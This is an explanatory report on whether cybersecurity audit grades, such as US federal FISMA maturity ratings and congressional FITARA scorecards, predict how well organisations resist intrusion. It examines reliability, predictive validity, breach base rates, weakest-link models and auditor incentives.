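# Do Security Audit Grades Predict Resistance to Intrusion?

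## What a security grade claims and how its validity is tested

A security grade is a judgement of how well an organisation protects its computers and data, given as a letter, a score, a maturity level, or a pass or fail. Governments use these grades to supervise their own departments, insurers to decide whom to cover, and companies to choose suppliers. In July 2026, for example, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2026), the independent watchdog inside the US Environmental Protection Agency, rated the agency's security programme at Level 4 out of 5, which federal guidance treats as effective. People who rely on such a grade want to know whether an organisation rated effective is harder to break into than one that is not.

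The EPA reached Level 4 on 19 of 25 metrics, which means that it collects measures of how well its policies and procedures work. This is a finding about management. An agency with this grade may well suffer fewer intrusions, because measuring its defences will probably reveal some of their weaknesses, but that link is a hypothesis that has to be tested against what attackers manage to do.

### Who grades, and what they examine

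In a self-assessment, an organisation grades itself against a stated list of requirements. *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes a similar practice in which the chief information officers of US federal agencies send the White House budget office hundreds of data points about their own systems every quarter.

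Other organisations pay an auditor. In a fiscal year 2026 report on CIGIE, the council of the federal inspectors general, the firm Brown & Company concluded that the council met the requirements for an effective level of security "for the selected information system evaluated". The verdict covers only that system.

A public watchdog, such as an inspector general, is formally independent of the management it grades. An outside observer can grade an organisation without its cooperation. Bitsight, a ratings company, scores firms from what anyone can see over the internet, such as how quickly they update software, which network ports they leave open and whether their machines send spam. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) used Bitsight scores that ranged from 300 to 820.

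In practice these types overlap. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Health and Human Services Compliance* rated the US health department "Not Effective" for fiscal year 2025, based on an audit by the accounting firm EY. The Energy Department's Office of Inspector General likewise hired KPMG to help assess the federal energy regulator. When GAO asked inspectors general whether the federal metrics were good, officials at one office could not answer because a contractor did their audit.

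Assessors also differ in what they examine. Some read documents to check, for example, whether the organisation has a written policy on access to its systems. Some test controls, the technical and organisational safeguards that a scheme asks for, to see whether they work from day to day. The Energy Department's watchdog did what it called limited testing of the energy regulator's controls and found that all the selected controls operated effectively. Very few assessors look at how an organisation fares under attack. A red team, a group authorised to attack as a real intruder would, provides such evidence, but by GAO's count only 318 of 6,218 civilian federal systems, about 5%, went through a red-team exercise in fiscal year 2022.

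The word "effective" blurs these differences. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), the guidance for federal inspectors under the information security law FISMA, refers them to a definition from NIST, the US standards institute. It defines a control as effective to the extent that it is "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The desired outcome is that the system meets its security requirements. An organisation that meets the right requirements will also keep intruders out, but one with the wrong requirements can be effective in this sense and still be easy to break into.

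### Resistance to whom

Intrusion resistance is best defined as the likelihood that an organisation withstands an attacker of stated skill, resources and time. The attacker must be specified because a company may turn away every criminal who sends the same forged email to a million addresses and still lose its files to a foreign intelligence service that can spend a year on the attack. The ranking of two organisations can also reverse when the attacker changes.

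A grade's claim also has to be about likelihood. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, since the next attacker may try something new. The federal guidance encourages inspectors to consider the threats their agency faces, but its five levels describe how an agency runs its procedures, so a reader who sees "Level 4" cannot tell which attackers the agency should be able to stop.

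The gap matters a good deal for AI model weights, which have no established security grade. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Governments and customers want a grade for how well weights are protected because they cannot inspect a developer's defences themselves and no one can recall a stolen copy. The research organisation RAND has therefore proposed five Security Levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should withstand.

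### Reliability and validity

The tools for judging a grade come from fields that have long had to judge tests, psychology and medicine above all.

Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor twice, would give the same grade. GAO's figures show that, for fiscal year 2021, the inspectors general of the EPA and the Department of Education each scored their agency at level 3 in all five areas they assessed, yet one rated the agency's programme effective and the other rated it not effective. The rules allowed this because inspectors may take an agency's mission, resources and risks into account. The budget office has defended that latitude as a source of useful context, while GAO objects that it makes the ratings hard to compare. The case does not measure reliability, since the two agencies may really have differed. A clean test would send two teams to the same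 agency in the same month and compare their ratings.

Assessors could agree perfectly and still be measuring the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a grade measures resistance to intrusion at all, as opposed to, say, diligence with paperwork. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, treat security as a latent factor: nobody observes it directly, so researchers infer it from indicators, as a psychologist infers intelligence from answers to test questions. A bad indicator then gives a confident reading of something else. Officials at one agency gave GAO an illustration. Imagine ten systems, nine of which consist of a single server that encrypts its stored data, while the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data and encrypt none of it. The agency can truthfully report that 90% of its systems encrypt stored data, although nine machines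 in about 100,000 do. The example is hypothetical, but the worry behind it is common: 12 of 24 chief information officers' offices and 10 of 23 inspectors general told GAO that the metrics do not always accurately evaluate their agency's programme. (These are opinions, and half of them come from offices with an interest in the result.)

Predictive validity is the degree to which a grade given now predicts later intrusions. Under the federal guidance, inspectors should consider the security incidents that an agency reported during the review period, so a poor grade may partly reflect a breach that has already happened. Comparing grades with breaches from the same year would therefore show a correlation even if grades did not predict later intrusions.

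Medical statisticians judge a forecast separately on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients, with higher predicted risks for those who fall ill than for those who stay well. The usual measure is the C-statistic, also called the AUC. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains that it is calculated by pairing each person who had the outcome with each person who did not, then counting the share of pairs in which the person who had the outcome also had the higher predicted risk. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk, about one in ten of them will have the outcome. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, stresses that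 the two are independent, so a model can rank patients perfectly and still greatly overestimate every patient's risk.

Whether a grade must be calibrated or only rank correctly depends on who is using it. A company choosing between two suppliers needs only the ranking, but an insurer setting a premium or a government deciding whether a danger is tolerable needs the actual risk. Most security grades come without a stated risk, so researchers can test their ranking but can't test their calibration until someone specifies what percentage a "B" or a "Level 4" stands for.

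### A worked example

Suppose that 2% of all organisations suffer a breach in a given year. This is the base rate, the share that suffers one whatever the grade. Suppose also that a grading scheme had failed 60% of the organisations that go on to suffer a breach, and 30% of the rest. By Bayes' rule:

- risk after a fail = (0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.30) = 0.012 / 0.306 = 3.9%
- risk after a pass = (0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.70) = 0.008 / 0.694 = 1.2%

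Out of 10,000 organisations, about 200 are breached, of which 120 had failed their audit and 80 had passed. Of the 9,800 that are not breached, 2,940 had failed and 6,860 had passed. So 3,060 organisations failed the audit, and 120 of them are breached.

Organisations that fail have more than three times the breach risk of those that pass, so the grade is informative. Yet 96% of failing organisations go the year without a breach, and 40% of all breaches happen to organisations that passed. A breach at a well-graded company or a quiet year at a badly graded one therefore does not refute the scheme. Counting ties as half, this imaginary grade has a C-statistic of 0.65, which is better than chance (0.5) but far from perfect (1).

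An insurer who took a fail to mean a 20% risk and a pass to mean 5% would leave the ranking of organisations unchanged but overestimate their risk four- or fivefold. If the yearly risks stayed constant and independent, about a third of the organisations that failed would be breached at least once within ten years, compared with 11% of those that passed.

The example also shows that a test of predictive validity needs a lot of data. A sample of 100 organisations would have about two breaches a year, roughly one on each side of the line, which is too few for any statistical method to detect a threefold difference.

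The 2% base rate is invented, but it isn't far from observed rates. Hu and colleagues followed 38,345 companies in health care, oil and gas, and retail, and found that between 1.00% and 1.55% of them had a recorded breach in each of three successive years. The difficulty is that these figures include only breaches that were recorded.

### Why recorded breaches are a poor yardstick

Some intrusions go unnoticed for a long time, and some are presumably never discovered. Russian hackers got into the development systems of SolarWinds, a software firm, as early as October 2019, and used its updates to get into its customers' networks. According to *The Economic Costs of Cyber Risk* (2021), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, they took data from US government agencies for more than a year before the security company FireEye exposed them in December 2020. A researcher who compared agencies'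 grades with their known breaches in the summer of 2020 would have missed these intrusions.

If all organisations missed the same share of intrusions, the recorded risks would be lower but the ratio between them would not change. But good security includes good detection, so organisations with better defences may also detect a larger share of intrusions. Suppose the passing organisations in the example noticed all 80 of their breaches, while the failing ones noticed a third of their 120. The recorded risks would be 1.2% after a pass and 1.3% after a fail, and the grade would look worthless even though the real risk was three times as high after a fail.

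Victims also leave some known intrusions unreported. Hu and colleagues warn that inconsistent reporting censors their data, and they cannot tell how much of the rise from 1.00% to 1.55% reflects more breaches and how much reflects better records. Hospitals are high-risk in their model, perhaps because patient data is valuable and perhaps partly because US health privacy law requires hospitals to report. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) adds that data sets from different sources are hard to compare and that attackers change their behaviour faster than the baselines can keep up. Even where reporting is compulsory, it is unclear what to count. US civilian agencies reported 30,659 incidents in fiscal year 2022, including lost equipment and misuse by staff as well as attacks, and only three were classed as major.

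Attackers also prefer companies with something worth stealing. Hu and colleagues reached an AUC of 76.5% using only a company's sector and number of employees, with no information about its security. Large companies also have more staff to deceive, so the appeal of the target does not fully explain this result. Valuable targets tend to spend more on defence and to suffer more attacks, so a naive comparison can make defence look harmful. Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics do produce such results, linking higher security spending or prompt updates to more compromise.

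Researchers disagree about how far statistics can fix this. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) reports that Verendel, after surveying the literature up to 2008, concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis". Woods and Böhme are more hopeful. They find that indicators of security explain an important part of the variation in compromise once a study accounts for the threat organisations face and how exposed they are, especially when the study uses several indicators together.

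A bad grade can also change the outcome it predicts. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) examined auditors' opinions on the internal controls of US listed companies, starting from the hypothesis that an adverse opinion prompts repairs, which then lower the risk of a breach. If that is right, a bad grade that leads to effective repairs will look like a false alarm because no breach follows.

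Researchers have looked for measures that depend less on the victim. *Risky Business* (2019) used infections by botnets, networks of hijacked computers, and found that a set of external measurements explained nearly half of the variation in infection rates between organisations (R² = 0.49). This is a strong relationship for the field, but common malware is a weak test, and an organisation free of it may still be open to a patient and well-funded attacker. Authorised intrusion tests come closer to the definition of resistance. The testers attack targets that real intruders might have passed over, and they know whether they got in, so the result doesn't depend on the victim detecting or disclosing the intrusion. The results hold for attackers with about the same skill as the testers and about as much time as the contract allowed.

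## How United States federal agencies are graded

US federal agencies make a good first case because the law requires an independent evaluation of each one every year, and many of the results are public. Congress passed this law, FISMA, in 2002 and rewrote it in 2014. According to Brown & Company's *Independent Audit of the Council of the Inspectors General* (2026), its main requirement is that each agency run a security programme for all its information and systems, including those that contractors run for it. The agency's managers report on the programme, and its inspector general or an outside auditor evaluates it separately. Most federal security grades combine the managers' reports with these evaluations.

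Since 2014, agencies have also had to report each year on their major incidents, including how far the affected systems complied with the rules at the time. Testing whether compliance predicts resistance to intrusion requires both kinds of information. The scheme has a large gap, however, because OMB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2025), the yearly instructions from the White House budget office, does not apply to national security systems, which are presumably among the networks that foreign intelligence services most want to enter.

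### What agencies report about themselves

OMB has used the figures it collects from agencies to grade them in more than one way. For some years it rated how well they managed risk. PubKGroup's *Government's Annual Cyber Report Shows Improvements Across the Board* describes an annual FISMA report in which 72 agencies earned the rating "managing risk", up from 62 in fiscal 2018 and 33 in fiscal 2017, when the ratings began. That is very fast progress for organisations with a lot of old equipment. Some of it may come from agencies learning what the assessment rewards, but the counts alone cannot show whether it does.

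In December 2022 OMB published a new set of metrics on a public website, with a percentage score for each agency. According to Executive Gov, 14 agencies scored above 80% and the Interior Department came last with 68%. The government's chief information security officer, Chris DeRusha, told Congress that the metrics were a representative sample of the work on the president's executive order on cybersecurity. A high score therefore means that an agency has done much of that work.

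### How an inspector general arrives at a rating

The inspectors general still use the fiscal 2025 metrics, which OMB and the inspectors' council developed and CISA publishes on its website. OMB and the council had planned to rework them for fiscal 2026, but on 17 March 2026 they told inspectors to use the old ones again. The instruction appears in the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *The Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), which evaluates a small agency over the twelve months that ended two weeks after the instruction was issued.

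Of the 25 metrics, 20 are core metrics that inspectors score every year and five are supplemental. The metrics are grouped into ten domains, and the domains into six functions from a NIST framework.

| Function | Domains |
|---|---|
| Govern | Cybersecurity governance; supply chain risk management |
| Identify | Risk and asset management |
| Protect | Configuration management; identity and access management; data protection and privacy; security training |
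| Detect | Continuous monitoring |
| Respond | Incident response |
| Recover | Contingency planning |

The inspector starts by giving each metric a maturity level from 1 to 5. One metric covers the agency's strategy for managing cyber risk. An agency without a strategy is at Level 1 (ad hoc). If it has written one down, including its priorities and how much risk it will accept, it is at Level 2 (defined), and if it follows the strategy consistently, it is at Level 3 (consistently implemented). At Level 4 (managed and measurable), it also collects data on whether the strategy works. At Level 5 (optimised), it also monitors the programme in near real time and adjusts the strategy as threats change.

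Core and supplemental metrics are then averaged separately. In an example from the guidance, an agency's five core metrics for the Identify function are rated 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4, so the function scores 18/5 = 3.6. The function scores are averaged in turn to give a score for the whole programme. These averages are not automatically rounded, so a 3.6 does not necessarily become a Level 4.

As a last step, inspectors use their judgement to decide whether a domain, a function or the whole programme is effective. They may call it effective with a score below Level 4 if that fits the agency's risks. OMB wants them to rely mainly on the core metrics, but also to consider other evidence, such as vulnerability scans, penetration tests, recent incidents, and earlier recommendations that the agency has yet to carry out. Inspectors must comment on every metric they rate below Level 4.

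### Averages and most common levels

Before fiscal 2023, inspectors gave each domain the most common level among its metrics rather than averaging the levels. The two rules can rank the same agencies in opposite order, as an invented example with five metrics shows.

| | Metric levels | Most common level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Agency B | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3 | 3.8 |

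A reaches the effective level under the old rule and B does not. Under the new rule neither reaches it, but B comes close while A falls below Level 3. A's two 1s had no effect on its result under the old rule, even though they mark weaknesses an intruder could exploit. Averaging lets them lower the score, but enough high marks elsewhere can still make up for them.

In fiscal 2025 OMB and the inspectors' council tried out a third rule in the background, without changing anyone's rating. They picked eight "foundational" metrics, including the inventories of hardware and software, because an agency can hardly monitor machines it does not know it has. The trial formula counts these twice:

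(2 × foundational metrics + 1 × remaining core metrics) / 3

Suppose an agency averages 3 on the eight foundational metrics and 4 on the 16 remaining core metrics. A plain average of all 24 is 3.67, and the trial formula gives 3.33. The agency's defences are the same in both cases, and the scores differ only because of a decision about which metrics matter most.

### How much is left to judgement

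The Gulf Coast council illustrates the last step well because it has so little to evaluate. Its network consists of laptops with no servers, and the chief information officer alone oversees it. The accounting firm RMA Associates evaluated the council for the Treasury's inspector general.

RMA's core averages for the six functions were 4, 3.8, 4.13, 4, 3.5 and 3.5, and averaged 3.82 overall. The firm's stated practice was to drop the decimals, which would make the programme Level 3, but it rated the programme Level 4 and effective, citing its judgement. It also rated all six functions effective, although three were at Level 3.

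A simple average of all 25 metrics would have given the council the same verdict without any judgement. The published averages imply that the metric levels add up to exactly 100, which makes the simple average 4.0. The 3.82 score leaves out the supplemental metrics and gives each function the same weight, however many metrics it contains.

RMA's verdict seems reasonable for an organisation with a few laptops. The council lost marks for not modelling attack scenarios, which would be a strange priority at its size. It had also had no security incidents, so RMA could not evaluate its measures of how well it handles them, and RMA rated incident response at Level 3. Some of the praise is hard to interpret. RMA wrote that the council monitored its risk programme "in near real-time, leveraging predictive analytics and threat intelligence", which is the wording the federal metrics use to define Level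 5. The description may be true of the council, but a reader can't tell from it what the evaluators saw.

Other auditors allow themselves less discretion. Brown & Company, which evaluated the inspectors' council in the same summer under the same metrics, wrote that a programme must reach Level 4 to be considered effective. The council reached Level 4, so the stricter rule did not affect its result, but an agency with a core average of 3.82 could get a different result depending on which firm evaluated it.

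The example in the 2025 metrics from OMB and the inspectors' council does little to clarify how agencies are graded. It rates an imaginary agency's Identify function effective at 3.6 and its Recover function not effective at 3.4, but gives no threshold between them. It also gives the Govern function a supplemental average of 3.4, although the three Govern metrics in the preceding table are rated 2, 3 and 2.

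### Are the ratings reliable?

GAO found in 2022 that inspectors general were using inconsistent methods. OMB has since switched from using the most common level to using averages, and a companion guide now suggests what evidence to collect and which tests to run. These changes probably make the calculation more uniform. They do less to standardize the two judgments on which evaluators can differ most, the choice between a 3 and a 4 on a single metric and the final verdict.

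GAO reported on the subject again in January 2024. Inspectors had rated 18 of 23 large civilian agencies not effective in fiscal 2021 and 15 of 23 in fiscal 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'*. In the same review, many agencies and inspectors doubted the accuracy of the metrics.

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *COR Biannual Scorecard* (2022) gives the average score behind each agency's 2021 verdict. Only three agencies averaged 4 or more: the General Services Administration (4.6), the National Science Foundation (4.2) and the foreign aid agency USAID (4.0). Five must have been rated effective, so at least two of those averaged below 4. One of them, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, may have owed its rating to the old rule. Its average was 3.8, which is what four functions at Level 4 and one at Level 3 would give, and its most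 common level would then be 4.

A later congressional scorecard, *Scorecard 18* (2024), contains the inspectors' scores for fiscal 2023. Across the 23 agencies, the correlation between the 2021 and 2023 scores is about 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Only the Education Department and the Department of Homeland Security moved by more than half a level, both upwards. The scores stayed this stable even though the scoring rule changed in between, so they are not just noise.

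It is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, however. The same office usually evaluates the same agency each year, and OMB encourages inspectors to draw on past evaluations. A lenient inspector who stays lenient would produce the same high correlation as a perfectly accurate one. (Real differences between agencies would too, of course, and they are probably a large part of it.)

*Scorecard 18* also prints OMB's progress score for each agency next to the inspector's score. The correlation between the two is only about 0.40, and with 23 agencies the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.7. Both scores summarize an agency's cybersecurity, but they cover different things, so they shouldn't be expected to match exactly. Knowing one gives only a rough idea of the other.

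The progress scores are also higher than the inspectors' scores, on average (90% against 77%) and at 18 of the 23 agencies. The State Department, for example, received a progress score of 96% and an inspector general's score of 60%.

### Letter grades from Congress

Members of Congress wanted something simpler than the agencies' FISMA reports, so in the 2000s a House committee turned them into report cards with letter grades. In the March 2006 edition, 13 of 24 agencies got a D or an F.

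The FITARA scorecard, named after a 2014 law on how agencies buy and manage information technology, succeeded these report cards. It first appeared in November 2015 and covers 24 large agencies. Most of it has little to do with security. In the September 2024 edition, the cyber grade is one of six that count equally towards an agency's overall grade. Others cover cloud purchasing and the move to new telephone and network contracts. The Defense Department has no cyber grade, so its overall A is based on the other five.

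Agencies pay attention to the scorecard, so it matters how the committee calculates the results. The Environmental Protection Agency's chief information officer said at the hearing on the July 2022 edition that he used them to set priorities and investments (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *FITARA 14.0*, 2022).

Until then the cyber grade had combined the inspectors' evaluations with each agency's progress towards the administration's security goals. In 2021 OMB stopped reporting on those goals. The committee then graded on the inspectors' scores alone, dividing each agency's average by 5, the top of the maturity scale. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Data Gaps Lower FITARA Scores* reports that the December 2021 edition had no Fs and six Ds, while this one had ten Fs and nine Ds. Of the 23 graded agencies, 18 dropped by at least one letter and none rose.

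The subcommittee's members knew about the missing data. Its Democratic chairman, Gerry Connolly, said that the administration had "only itself to blame for the grades". The senior Republican, Jody Hice, first said that ten failing agencies should be a red flag, then called the cyber grades "of little value" because of the missing data. Both of Hice's remarks are understandable, but grades of little value would not be much of a warning. GAO's witness, Carol Harris, called the lack of data troubling and wanted a broader set of measures.

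Because the scorecard divided the inspectors' score by 5, an agency at Level 4 throughout, which OMB regards as effective, got 80%, a B, even with no data missing. An agency at Level 3 throughout got 60%, a D, and anything lower was an F. By September 2024 the scorecard divided the inspectors' score by 4, so Level 4 was worth 100% and anything above it earned extra credit. The General Services Administration reached 113%. The scorecard then averaged the result with OMB's progress score.

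The table below applies each formula to the inspectors' scores printed on the two scorecards, with the usual cut-offs of 90, 80, 70 and 60% and no rounding. The first and last rows show the grades the agencies actually received.

| Inspectors' scores | Formula | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 | Divide by 5 (July 2022 scorecard) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Fiscal 2021 | Divide by 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
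| Fiscal 2023 | Divide by 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fiscal 2023 | Divide by 4 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Fiscal 2023 | Divide by 4, then average with progress score (September 2024 scorecard) | 8 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of agencies with failing grades fell from ten to zero, but the inspectors' average score rose only from 3.06 to 3.10. Under the 2022 formula, 13 agencies would have failed in 2024. The new formula changed the divisor, which removes all but one of these Fs, and added the progress scores, which remove the last F and all the Ds.

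The health department's score, for example, rose from a failing 52% in July 2022 to 88% five months later, when OMB released its progress scores. Its inspector general's average was 2.6 for both fiscal 2021 and fiscal 2023.

The 2024 formula may be as good as the 2022 one, since dividing by 4 makes sense if Level 4 is the target, and OMB's data may well include something that inspectors miss. But a grade that changes this much with its formula can't be compared across years, and it would be a poor choice for studying whether grades predict intrusions. The inspectors' underlying scores are more promising, and the statistical evidence on federal agencies, covered later, relies largely on similar ratings.

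### The current state of the grades

The latest scorecard is from September 2024. MeriTalk's *Walkinshaw Eyes FITARA Revival, Major Federal IT and Cybersecurity Reforms*, written after the November 2026 midterm elections, reports that the House committee's Republican majority stopped holding scorecard hearings in 2023 and that Connolly, who has since died, kept releasing scorecards independently. His former chief of staff, Representative James Walkinshaw, now wants Congress to bring back a revised scorecard that gives cybersecurity higher priority.

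Inspectors general still publish their evaluations, which can be hard to reconcile with other official assessments of the same agency. GAO chose the Small Business Administration as a source of good practice, but its inspector general rated it below the baseline in nine of the ten domains for fiscal 2025. Both assessments could be correct, since an agency can do a few things very well and still have weak controls in most areas.

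The Department of Veterans Affairs disputes its latest audit, which Jamison (2026) reported on in July 2026 in *VA FISMA Audit Flags Security Gaps, Issues 19 Recommendations*. The 2024 scorecard already showed a wide gap between the score for the department's reported progress (95%) and the inspector general's score (61%). The scorecard averaged the two to 78% and gave the department a C.

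## Theory: why grades and resistance to attack can diverge

A well-graded organisation could be easy to break into for several reasons. The inspectors' ratings are averages, so good scores can offset a bad one, but an intruder may need only one way in. Organisations may also work on whatever earns them points, and the worst of them may look for a lenient grader. Finally, nobody can confirm by observation that a system is secure. There is a serious reply to each of these arguments, but its strength depends mostly on who is attacking.

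### Averages and weakest links

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian uses a city wall to describe three ways a system's reliability can depend on the people who maintain it. If the wall's strength comes from all the builders' work added together, reliability depends on total effort. If attackers can get over the wall at its lowest point, reliability depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, reliability depends on the best shot. Varian models people who each choose how hard to work, but the distinction also applies to the routes into a single organisation, such as its email, remote log-in and suppliers. An average score treats these routes as a case of total effort.

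Suppose an attacker can enter by ten routes. Organisation A stops 99% of attacks on nine of them and 20% on the tenth, perhaps an old, forgotten server. Organisation B stops 85% on all ten. A's average is 91% and B's is 85%, so A gets the better grade. The table shows how often each organisation keeps out different attackers, assuming that outcomes on different routes are independent.

| Attacker | A holds | B holds |
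|---|---|---|
| Tries one route at random | 91% | 85% |
| Tries five routes at random | 57% | 44% |
| Tries every route | 18% | 20% |
| Finds the weakest route and tries only that | 20% | 85% |

A does better against anyone who chooses routes at random, even someone who tries nine of the ten (A keeps that attacker out 26% of the time, and B 23%). B has a large lead only against an attacker who knows which route is weak. In this example, the average misleads mainly because an attacker may know the weak route, and much less because an attacker may try many routes.

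The figures for an attacker who tries every route depend heavily on the assumption that the outcomes on different routes are independent. If B stops 85% of attacks on each route because one alert team watches all ten, a team that catches an attacker once will probably catch them again, and B could stop such attackers far more than 20% of the time, up to 85%. A stops at most 20% of attackers who try every route, because its tenth route lets in 80% of attacks.

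However, an attacker who gets in may still be stopped. The essay *weakest link fallacy* argues that a properly designed system does not fail when its weakest link does. In one of its examples, a fraudster abuses a card number, the operator blacklists it, and card readers stop accepting it, so the fraud can't go on for long. Monitoring a company's internal network has a similar benefit. If A catches 80% of intruders before they reach anything valuable, it withstands 84% of attacks on its worst route (1 − 0.8 × 0.2), almost as many as B does without monitoring.

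In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) measures a system's security by its cost to break, the "lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in that system". The weakest link is therefore the cheapest route of attack, and securing any other route doesn't change the cost to break. According to Schechter, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, unless the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

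The main reply to the weakest-link model starts from the fact that most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed, although many of them must have a weak link somewhere. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the economics of attacking in bulk. Someone who attacks a million people can't profitably study each of them, so an attack has to pay off on average. Such an attacker faces the sum of everyone's efforts rather than each person's weakest point. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

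This is convincing for mass attacks on ordinary users, but less so for an organisation that has something a particular attacker wants, because that attacker may be willing to pay for the research. Varian's model helps to explain the difference. Suppose each unit of effort costs the defender c and the attacker d, and that the defender gains v if the system survives and the attacker gains w if it fails. If c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough security to keep the attacker away. If c/v is larger, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A rise in w can therefore move an organisation from the first case to the second with no change in its controls, and so probably none in its grade.

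The attacker's costs can change too. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a May 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues on how language models could affect the economics of hacking. In the paper's simple model, an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and writing the code to exploit it. If that cost collapses, attackers can profit from targets that were not worth attacking before. Florêncio and Herley's reply depends on attacks being too expensive to tailor, so it would be somewhat weaker.

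One remedy for the averaging problem is a minimum standard for every route. Varian finds that in the weakest-link case, the law has to set a level of due care and hold liable only those who fall below it, because making people pay for the damage when the system fails is generally not enough. A grading scheme could likewise fail any organisation that falls below a set level on any one control, and A would then fail at any threshold above 20%. But this protects only against weaknesses on the assessor's list, which may not include the forgotten server. Large organisations probably have more such omissions. Weakest-link systems in Varian's model similarly become less reliable as more people join, because a bigger group is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome.

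### Effort follows the score

Schechter also describes what happens when people judge products by counting their security features. Competitors quickly copy features such as strong encryption, and every company goes on claiming that its product is the most secure. He thinks this can even make products less secure, because developers spend time adding poorly tested features when they should be repairing weaknesses. (He gives no data for this, but it is easy to believe.)

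An organisation can do the same with its controls. Suppose a grading scheme covers only nine of B's ten routes, and B shifts effort away from the tenth until it stops 90% of attacks on the nine and 50% on the tenth. Its grade rises from 85% to 90%. It also stops an attacker who picks a route at random 86% of the time, up from 85%, but its rate against an attacker who knows about the tenth route drops from 85% to 50%.

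The reply is that grades are meant to shift effort. If a scorecard rewards controls that keep intruders out, it is good when an agency sets its priorities by it. The concern is then whether an organisation can earn the points without doing the work. It can easily write a software update policy before an auditor's visit. Faking up-to-date software on a random sample of machines is much harder, and an organisation that updates every machine an auditor might pick has largely achieved the policy's purpose.

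This reply implies that a grade can lose its predictive validity because the scheme behind it succeeded. If a scheme leads every organisation to adopt the control that matters most, they will all score well on that control, and the score will no longer distinguish those that suffer intrusions from those that don't.

### Who volunteers, and who pays the auditor

Some grades are voluntary, and the organisations that seek them may not be typical. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examines the seals that websites displayed to show visitors that they were trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, a seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to obtain one than untrustworthy sites are. If the certifier barely checks, and dishonest sites gain the most from looking honest, untrustworthy sites can be more likely to obtain a seal, an effect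 economists call adverse selection.

Edelman checked about half a million popular sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. By these measures, 5.4% of the sites certified by TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

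TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out had never held a seal and was on its customer list by mistake. Edelman relied on TRUSTe's published lists, so his count may include a few such errors, but more than half of the 50 sites would have to be listed by mistake to close the gap.

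TRUSTe's stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things its seal did not cover. The seal covered privacy notices and choices about personal data, and its rules did not restrict adware or the volume of email, so a site could obey every rule and still fail the tests. Edelman thinks users care about adware and junk mail whatever the rules cover. Both points seem partly right, and they apply to security certificates too, since customers can easily assume that an auditor examined more than it did. But junk mail and adware are not intrusions, so Edelman's percentages can't be applied to intrusions.

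Edelman sees a better model in BBBOnLine, a certifier that examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1.0%) were untrustworthy, but its advantage over uncertified sites is not statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads the estimated difference is in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine was also slow to review applicants. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

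A compulsory grade avoids the problem of who volunteers, but a grader may still want to please whoever pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants must hire an auditor to measure their emissions every year. They worked with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. The rest got a new one with four parts:

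- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than the estimated cost of taking and analysing the samples.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

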